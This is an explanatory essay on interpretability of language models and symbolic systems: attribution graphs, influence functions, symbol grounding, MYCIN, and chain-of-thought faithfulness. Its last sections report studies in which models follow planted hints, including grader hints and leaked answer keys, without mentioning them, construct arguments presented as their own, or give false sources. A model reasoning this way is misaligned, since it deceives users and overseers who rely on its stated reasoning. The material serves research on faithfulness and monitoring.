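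To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can copy a vector from one run into another. They might run a model on "A hobby caught a moth. Did a bird catch something?" and again with "fox" in place of "hobby". The answers should be "yes" and "no". The prey is a moth rather than a swallow because a second bird in the sentence could produce the right answer by accident. The researchers then repeat the hobby run but, in one layer, replace the vector at "hobby" with the vector at "fox" from the fox run. If the answer changes to "no", something in that vector affects it.

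The vectors also differ in everything else that distinguishes hobbies from foxes, including size and number of legs. Swapping only the part along a "bird" direction is more precise, but researchers must first find the right direction. If a swap changes nothing, the model may still have the same information elsewhere, for example in a vector at a later word. Careful researchers therefore test many layers and positions, and also test swaps that should have no effect.

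### An attribution graph

Swaps test one suspected step at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for mapping many steps at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

The first step is to build a replacement model. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the output of the small neural network in each layer using features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, only a small fraction of them active at any one word. For a particular text, the program then adds error terms to correct for what the features miss, and copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each position to every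 other.

With those patterns fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If s has an activity of 4 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 2 to the input of t. Feature t becomes active if the sum of all such contributions passes a threshold. In the attribution graph, the nodes are the features, the words of the text, the error terms and the possible outputs, and the links are the contributions. A full graph can have millions of links even for a short text, so the program removes the weakest links, and researchers group related features by hand.

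Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together with the Texas features, these raise the probability of "Austin". This looks like two steps of reasoning, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.

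They then had to test these steps in the original model, because the graph describes only the replacement. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. In the most informative experiment, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching text about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorized the phrase with "Dallas" and "Austin".

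But the graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so memorized association seems to contribute too. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes for almost every text they studied. The routes in a language model combine in different proportions, and some work against each other, whereas any one of several proofs is enough to establish a conclusion.

### What the graph leaves out

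Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they explain only a small part of what the model does.

The largest gap in the 2025 method is that it doesn't explain attention. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the later one but doesn't show why the model made the connection. The model probably looks for what followed "Aunt" the last time. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B beside "1945" without showing why the model had chosen 1945.

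The hobby question could have the same problem. A graph might link a "bird" feature to the answer "yes" without showing why the information came from "hobby" instead of "swallow", even though that is what distinguishes a correct answer from an accidental one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) presented a way to explain attention patterns by the features that produce them, and added this information to the graphs.

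Error terms leave another gap, because they have no inputs in the graph and no readable meaning. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware that contained misspelled, oddly capitalized words, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer may require knowing what suppressed these features.

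Pruning a graph to make it readable removes still more. A completeness score of 1 would mean that no influence came from errors or removed nodes. For one made-up acronym, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70, while keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how closely the replacement resembles the original. Without error terms, their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model produced the same next word as the original for half of the texts in a test that excluded easy cases. Error terms make the outputs identical for the text under study, but the replacement could still reach them by different steps. To check this, they made the same small changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. A separate comparison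 of links was more encouraging, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off in the original.

The replacement model can differ from the original in ways that make it easier to read. On a puzzle about capitals and countries, the graph for a version with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version, which Anthropic prefers, reduced them to one. But the longer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the shorter graph left out. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is less accurate, though easier to read.

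Other researchers can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

### Back to the training data

Even a complete graph for the hobby question would trace the answer only as far as the model's weights. Researchers can trace a solver's answer to the stored fact that hobbies are falcons. To find the equivalent for a language model, they have to identify which training texts gave the weights their values.

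Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a training example had counted for slightly more. If L(z) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on a training text z, and L(q) is its loss on the question and answer under study, the influence of z on q is approximately

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L measures how changing each weight affects the loss, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. The result is positive if learning from training example z pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. For example, the sentence "The hobby is a small falcon" might score highly for the answer "yes".

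H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes an exact calculation impossible for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation for models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential texts often shared a theme with the output instead of its wording. But influence fell to almost nothing when the key phrases were in reverse order, so a text that mentions falcons first and hobbies second might contribute little to a sentence with the opposite order. Influence scores are also poor predictors of the effect of removing a text and retraining the model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that for neural networks the scores correspond more closely to the effect of adjusting the trained model while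 keeping its predictions close to what they were.

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simpler method. Within seconds, it searches trillions of words of training text for long passages that match a model's output word for word (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It can do this for the institute's OLMo models because their training data is public.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. It doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the model relied on that document, since the same fact may occur in thousands of others. The lack of a match proves little, because the model may have learned the fact from different wording. The answer to the hobby question is just "yes", which occurs in countless documents unrelated to birds. If the model also wrote that the hobby is a small falcon, OLMoTrace might find a bird guide with the same phrase.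 That guide would help a reader check the statement, but the model may have produced the "yes" without relying on it.

### Several explanations for the same answer

Two people who trace the same proof will find the same premises, but researchers have found that the methods described above often don't produce this kind of agreement.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only about 30% of their features in common between runs. This may happen because a vector can have several good decompositions, as in the "falconry" example, and the starting weights may determine which one an autoencoder learns. A researcher who finds a "bird of prey" feature in one run may find separate features for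 hawks and owls in the next.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the choice of autoencoder matters. Using a type that keeps a fixed number of features active, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs, where 1 would mean identical directions. This is compatible with the earlier result, which counts only close matches, while the 0.80 figure averages over good and bad ones. If a feature reappears in several runs, that is some evidence that it belongs to the model, but a feature found only once may still be real.

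Circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour, have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively. One task was XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers for all four possible inputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

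Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and many logical readings of a single circuit. When they proposed algorithms first and then looked for them in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in more than one place. They suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique, and that one that predicts what the network will do and allows people to change it may be good enough for many purposes. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct an error, but less so for someone who asks whether the model answered "yes" because a hobby is a bird. The networks were also tiny, and nobody can search a large language model in the same way.

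*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about swaps. Suppose a researcher thinks a model computes the variable B, "the catcher is a bird", on the way to its answer. To test this, the researcher needs a reversible map that separates the model's vector into B and everything else. The researcher swaps B's value between the hobby and fox runs, translates the result back into a vector, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.

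The test is unreliable if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. As long as every input leaves a different vector, the map can in effect identify the input, compute B itself, and choose a vector that leads to the predicted answer after the swap. The model then passes the test even if it never computes B. Sutter and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions such maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps achieved a perfect score on a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, even though the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

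Powerful probes raise the same problem, and the remedies are similar. Researchers can allow only simple maps, most often linear ones. A simple map can do less of the computing itself, but it may miss anything the model represents in a more complicated way, as Sakata and colleagues suspected of Qwen's hierarchies. Researchers can also run the same test on an untrained network, as a control task, and check whether the map works on sentences they didn't use to find it. This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment, because its features came from a transcoder trained to reproduce the model's computations, not from a search for states and capitals. However, the choice of transcoder and the grouping of features still left room for other explanations.

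### A trace beside a proof

For the hobby question, an attribution graph and a proof might both lead from "hobby" through "bird" to "yes". Anyone can check by hand that line 13 of the proof follows from lines 7 and 12. To check the "bird" step in the graph, a researcher has to suppress it in the original model and measure the effect, which may depend on how strongly the researcher suppresses it and on the wording of the question. Unlike a premise in a proof, the step can contribute partially. If suppressing it makes "yes" only a little less likely, the rest of the contribution came from other routes or from parts that nobody has labelled.

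The proof, though, starts from HobbyFalcon. When a language model chose that sense for the parser, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the prompt included WordNet definitions, the solver has no record of why the model chose the falcon over the pastime. Tracing that choice requires probes, swaps and attribution graphs, with all their uncertainties.

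## Does a readable label show what a symbol means?

The hobby proof is easy to follow partly because its symbols have English names, such as Falcon and Bird. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that such names can mislead the people who choose them. He mocked AI researchers, including himself, for using "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009) explains in a blog post that these names describe what the programmer would like part of a program to do instead of what it does. For instance, a procedure called UNDERSTAND might only look up words in a table.

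*Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, repeats one of McDermott's examples. It is a link in a semantic network, a graph of concepts joined by labelled links:

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

The line IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) reminds people of what they know about happiness, but the program has only two names and a link. McDermott suggested replacing a name with an arbitrary code and checking whether the programmer still admires the result. Replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious", although the program runs exactly as before.

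### The hobby proof without names

The same test is easy to apply to the running example. Here every English name gets a code:

| | English names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Catching(e1), Catcher(e1,h), HobbyFalcon(h), CaughtThing(e1,s), SwallowBird(s) | G1(e1), G2(e1,h), G3(h), G4(e1,s), G5(s) |
| Stored facts | HobbyFalcon(x) → Falcon(x), Falcon(x) → Bird(x) | G3(x) → G6(x), G6(x) → G7(x) |
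| Question | Catching(e), Catcher(e,x), Bird(x), CaughtThing(e,y)? | G1(e), G2(e,x), G7(x), G4(e,y)? |

The solver reaches the empty clause in the same six steps and answers yes. It checks only whether two symbols are the same, so the names make no difference to the proof. A sound proof holds for any meanings that make its premises true, so the coded version would work equally well for the text "A nurse bought a sandwich" and the question "Did a person buy something?", with G3 meaning "nurse", G6 meaning "health worker" and G7 meaning "person".

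The names do matter outside the solver. A lexicographer reads them when adding facts, and a person checking the proof needs them to judge whether the premises are true. They can also affect a neural parser that builds its symbols by copying words.

A name can also be wrong without causing an error in the proof. Suppose a parser writes HobbyFalcon for every use of the word "hobby". The solver would then derive from "Stamp collecting is a hobby" that stamp collecting is a bird. In that system, the symbol stands for anything the text calls a hobby, but a reader going by its name would think it meant only the falcon.

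### Symbol grounding

Yudkowsky's version of the test replaces all the names at once. He argues that the suggestive English names can't be recovered once they are deleted, so nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072,G1073) was about happiness or hamburgers.

This is true of a single link, but a large set of facts can rule out many readings. The solver in the hobby example also had the fact that every swallow is a bird, which under the sandwich reading would mean that every sandwich is a person. Someone with a copy of WordNet could probably recognize much of a coded version from the pattern of its links. But swapping the codes of two kinds of falcon with nothing below them in the hierarchy would not change that pattern. This method also works only for someone who has a copy with readable names and already knows what those names mean.

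In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who read them. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to perception.

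Yudkowsky likewise asks whether a system could recover a piece of knowledge after losing it. If a program loses the stored fact Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen, a person must enter it again unless the program can work it out by adding. Similarly, someone who has only heard facts about beavers may not recognize one, unlike someone who has watched a beaver chew through a log.

A solver fails this test for the link from "falcon" to "bird", since it has no way to get from one to the other once that link is deleted. A language model could relearn the link from other text. Text consists of symbols too, but the picture experiment by Xu and colleagues shows at least a limited connection to what birds look like. Passing the test wouldn't make a system interpretable, because a system could relearn everything it knows and still be impossible for people to read.

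### Wentworth's argument

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, extends the objection to symbolic models in general. The 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* had already questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Wentworth's main example is a small causal graph of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

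The graph's mathematics doesn't depend on its labels, though they make it look easy to interpret. Wentworth points out that the same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If the labels were random strings, the graph would have the same content but be much harder to read.

Wentworth's argument depends on his definition of interpretability as connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. For a neural network, success might mean finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees. The equivalent for a symbolic model would be to remove all the labels and work out from the rest of the model what each symbol stands for. Wentworth considers this basically the same problem and thinks researchers are no better at solving it for symbolic models. He adds that neural networks at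 least look as hard to understand as they are, whereas a node labelled "sprinkler" gives people a false sense of understanding.

Readable node labels don't show what the links mean either. *Bayesian Networks Are Not the Solution to …* (2021), a paper from the makers of Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, discusses networks like Pearl's, in which links show how the probability of one thing depends on another. People often interpret the links as causes. This is reasonable for sprinklers and wet streets, but having a male sibling is what having a brother means, not a cause of it.

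### Replies to Wentworth

Many commenters on the post accepted that a label proves nothing but denied that labels were the only reason to find symbolic models easier to interpret. One distinguished between following how a model's parts produce its output and knowing what those parts refer to. In the coded hobby proof, for example, even people who don't know that it concerns birds can check each step. This shows that Wentworth's definition leaves out traceability, but it doesn't refute his argument about reference.

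Another commenter argued that structure is useful because it limits the computations a system can perform. Someone else added that if researchers discovered a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a huge probabilistic graph, they would count this as great progress, even if they couldn't read the graph. People who build such a graph know the algorithm from the start. A solver's rules of inference are also known, and they don't change from one question to the next.

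A related reply was that neural networks don't come already divided into concepts. Researchers first have to find a "bird" feature, and autoencoders trained on the same data can divide a model's vectors differently. G7, by contrast, is a single symbol wherever it occurs, so people who don't know its meaning can still find where it is used.

In an exchange collected in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin argued that interpretability matters mainly for understanding why a system might be wrong. If a hand-written tree detector looks for green pixels, its makers can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that this detector isn't interpretable, because anyone who takes its output to mean "tree" has misinterpreted it. Both are right that the label can mislead, but the rule is simple enough for people to discover this and describe what the program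 really detects, which is harder with a neural network.

Khripin also pointed out that people can design a symbol's connection to the world. The value of "sprinkler" might come from a sensor on the valve. A neural network trained for accuracy could learn to overrule the sensor, which might protect it from a faulty reading, but it would be hard to tell when the network would do this. Another commenter gave the example of a driving system with a separate part for predicting lane boundaries, which engineers can train and test on that task alone. Dividing a system this way may reduce performance, because a system trained as a whole can find solutions its designers didn't think of.

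Wentworth answered that large hand-written programs have the same problem. Their variables often stop matching their names, which causes many ordinary bugs. He agreed that the problem is much worse in learned systems of the same size.

Symbolic models may also be smaller. A review of Wentworth's post compares a neural network that needs N unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic program that needs M for the same task. If N is 5,000 and M is 5, the program is clearly easier to interpret, but if N is a quadrillion and M is a trillion, people can't understand either. The reviewer therefore thought the post's title was too strong, and that it would be more defensible to say logical and probabilistic systems can also be "giant inscrutable messes".

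### Large symbolic models that learn from data

A symbolic model must be able to do similar work to a language model for the comparison to be fair, and people probably could not write all of it by hand. If a program learns the symbolic model from data instead, some of these replies are much weaker.

*Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) explains why sparse hierarchical graphs are hard to learn. The program must learn both which nodes to connect and how they affect one another, and the functions that relate them can be arbitrary and nonlinear. A learned graph could therefore contain parts that are as hard to understand as a neural network.

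The argument from human design then applies only to the parts that people still design. A commenter who works on probabilistic programming pointed out that people can still design a lot, because researchers can restrict the search to programs built from meaningful pieces, as they have done for programs that generate handwritten characters. Language models might also suggest names for the pieces. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted that this could work for handwriting but doubted that it would work for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated.

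Fewer parameters help only if the number is small enough for people to deal with. Byrnes thought that a probabilistic model might need fewer nodes than a neural network, but still expected general intelligence to take millions, billions or trillions of them. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, except where people already understand the process well, as in some physics experiments, or where the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

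A graph with good labels could still be too large to understand. Nathan Helm-Burger imagined one with a billion nodes, each with an accurate description several paragraphs long. He thought it would be somewhat easier to interpret than a neural network but still far too complex to trust with critical decisions. He guessed that switching from a neural network to such a graph would provide between 0.1% and 0.5% of the progress needed to make large models safe to trust.

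Some of the difficulty of interpreting a model comes from the complexity of the world it represents. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they learn about, and that their matrix operations are comparatively simple. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, makes a similar argument about facts that people enter by hand. "Tires are usually black" needs qualifications about other colours, mud and so on, and a program with enough such facts would become too long and complicated to understand.

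One commenter offered game engines, Pixar's rendering software and epidemic simulators as counterexamples. These are large symbolic models that people can use and interpret, even if no individual understands any of them completely. They show that size alone doesn't make a symbolic model unreadable. But people designed them, mostly for subjects with well-developed theories, so they are weak evidence about models learned from data.

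The argument for a visible inference procedure holds up best. Someone in the discussion objected that a decision tree (a series of tests leading to an answer) large enough to imitate GPT-3, a 2020 language model, wouldn't be interpretable. People could trace any single answer, but would find it very hard to predict the tree's behavior in new situations. A program synthesis researcher replied that being able to trace each answer is already an improvement on neural networks.

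A solver with a billion learned rules can still list the rules behind an answer, and another program can check every step. But if one of those rules is G6(x) → G7(x), people have to find out what G6 and G7 stand for before they can judge whether the rule is true. They would need to look at the sentences in which the symbols occur and test unusual cases, much as researchers do when they label the features of a neural network.

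### Cyc as a dictionary for neural networks

Cyc is an attempt to write down common sense in a formal language. Its makers have spent more than 1,000 person-years entering facts by hand, such as the fact that air can pass through a screen door. Cyc is supposed to have a separate symbol for each meaning of an English word, so "hobby" would have one symbol for the falcon and another for the pastime.

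Byrnes once proposed paying Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, to make the whole knowledge base public. He wanted to use Cyc as the human side of an interface to a trained model, though he didn't expect Cyc itself to lead to general intelligence. Researchers would match Cyc's concepts to parts of the model, then check whether the model was consistent with the facts that Cyc stores about each concept. Inconsistencies in some area would suggest that the match was wrong.

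For example, researchers might match Cyc's symbol for the falcon to a direction in a language model's vectors, then check whether the model associates that direction with flying and having feathers. If the model associates it with weekend activities instead, the direction probably represents falconry. This check tests a symbol's label against the facts connected to the symbol, so it relies on more than a readable name. But it could still confuse two falcons if Cyc stores the same facts about both, and it would be less useful where Cyc or the model is wrong.

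The main objection was that language models could generate similar knowledge for less money. The commenter Gwern guessed that Cycorp might cost $25 million and thought researchers could do a lot with existing models for that sum. Another commenter had the impression that nothing really useful had come of Cyc. Byrnes was open to other ways of producing the knowledge but wondered how a program would generate unambiguous labels, such as one for "friend" in the Quaker sense. Ambiguity is less of an obstacle now that language models can often pick the right sense from WordNet's definitions. Byrnes acknowledged that ordinary language might be better than Cyc for some purposes and suggested using both.

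In January 2026 Byrnes added a note calling the post "terribly outdated in several respects" and referring readers to the revised version of his series on brain-like AI, meaning future systems that learn in ways similar to the human brain. In his announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he warns against relying on interpretability to make such systems safe. People may never understand some of what a system learns, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if they could understand any one entry with enough effort, they would have millions to interpret.

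The system would also keep learning, so a label that was right last month might be wrong today. Pausing it for every new inspection would put its makers at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. Byrnes considers these problems serious whether or not a brain-like system is easier to read than a language model. He still supports interpretability as one part of a safety plan.

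## Are the explanations faithful?

A faithful explanation states what actually produced an answer. Researchers can test this by changing a fact or feature and running the system again. Removing a fact that the explanation cites should change the answer, while changing something it leaves out should make no difference. The hobby proof passes both tests, since it needs the link from "falcon" to "bird" but not the one from "swallow" to "bird". The experiment that swapped Texas features for California ones applied the same principle to check an attribution graph.

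An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The explanation may be wrong, or it may be true and the system reached the same answer by another route, such as a second proof or a parallel path inside a language model.

The proof is faithful to the derivation because it consists of the steps the solver took. But it doesn't show why the parser read "hobby" as a bird or why anyone stored the fact that falcons are birds, which someone who asks why the program answered yes may want to know.

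### The reasons behind MYCIN's rules

MYCIN's developers met this problem when they tried to use the program, a 1970s medical system, to teach students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, describes what MYCIN could and couldn't explain. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. If the user types WHY, it prints the rule it is trying to apply: a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY prints the rule that depends on this fact. A third leads to Rule 543, which treats the use of corticosteroids by a patient with bacterial meningitis as evidence for E. coli and two other bacteria. These explanations are faithful because MYCIN did ask its question in order to apply those rules.

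But MYCIN couldn't explain the rules themselves. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but such justifications, in Clancey's words, "lie outside of the rule base". A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection.

The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to explain. A rule's author might have had a good medical reason to put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", but the program stored only the order. It tried competing rules in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them. If a student asked why MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids, an entirely faithful answer could be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, which would not help the student learn medicine.

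MYCIN also had no stored statement that E. coli is a bacterium. Clancey found that links of this kind, from specific terms to more general ones, made rules easier to explain. For example, one rule goes directly from a low white blood cell count to three bacteria. It makes more sense to a student who knows that a low count is a form of weakened immunity and that these bacteria normally live in the body. Clancey describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by attaching them to the steps of a typical infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the symptoms.

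These added reasons weren't necessarily what had led doctors to the rules. When asked to justify a rule they followed, doctors often couldn't, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating glucose, even though research had discredited this explanation. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

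### Attention weights

Early attempts to explain neural language models often relied on attention weights, the numbers that set how much information an attention head takes from each word. If a head takes most of its information from "hobby", a program can highlight that word as the reason for the answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that the weights could often be changed drastically with nearly the same output, which suggested that the highlighted words hadn't determined the answer. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argued that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so training might never produce a model with such weights. It also argued, fairly, that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, but this doesn't show that attention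 weights are faithful. Researchers still have to test them for each model, and even a reliable weight doesn't show what information the head took from a word.

### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many present-day models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. People can easily take these steps for a record of how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

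One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after someone corrupts its reasoning, the written steps probably didn't produce that answer. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. How much the answer changed varied considerably from task to task.

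Another test changes something in the prompt that the reasoning may not mention. Suppose the prompt asks the hobby question and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is no. A model that would otherwise have answered yes might now answer no and write that a hobby is a pastime. This argument is easy to follow, but it doesn't mention the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions could change models' answers without being mentioned in the written reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that this result rules out only the simplest account, in which the question determines the written steps and the steps alone determine the answer.

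In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

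Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. A language model acting as judge then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

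| What the prompt said about the wrong answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata lists it | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

(The sixth type, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed what the models chose.)

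These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and then used three other models, raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6% and the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Possible reasons include more explicit hints, changes to the model and a more lenient judge.

A larger rerun, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its newer models followed such hints too rarely for the test to be useful, but in the rerun every Claude model followed some of them. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning appeared far more faithful than in the original 2025 study, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a result close to the published one.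 Without correct labels, we can't tell which judge is right. The newest GPT models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, which might have left out mentions of the hints.

Many users read only the final answer, which mentions hints less often than the reasoning does. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% of the reasoning texts and 0% of the answers.

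Hint tests can also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman, 2025) found that other measures often rated reasoning as faithful when a hint test had rated it unfaithful. A hint can change the written steps, and those steps can then change the answer, even if they don't mention the hint. Such reasoning is incomplete, but it did help produce the answer. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they had room to write more.

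### When the written steps are necessary

A model can use the professor's opinion without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect its written reasoning to mention that opinion. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this changes when a model has to work through a hint in writing to use it. They tested only Google's Gemini models.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published stronger evidence in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). Researchers gave three models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The answers were integers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without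 written steps. The researchers found only three runs in which the model might have used the clue without mentioning it or showing how it had solved it.

This is a looser standard than the one in the hint tests. METR gives the example of the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model passes if it writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, because it has shown the calculation despite giving a false source for it. Models were not reliably faithful by the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even when the clues were complex. Still, another model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. That may be good enough for someone who wants to catch a model doing something in particular. However, METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, which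 may also have made them mention the clues more.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated Emmons's test on eleven models from six families. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, it fell close to zero for most models. But the models may simply have ignored hints that took effort, so this doesn't prove that having to calculate made them mention the hint.

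Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have done that reasoning silently. This openness may depend on training. When they gave simple hints to the language model OLMo 3 at several stages of its training, its behavior changed. After training on example answers, it often found the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it would go with the hint. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

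### An influence that needs no working out

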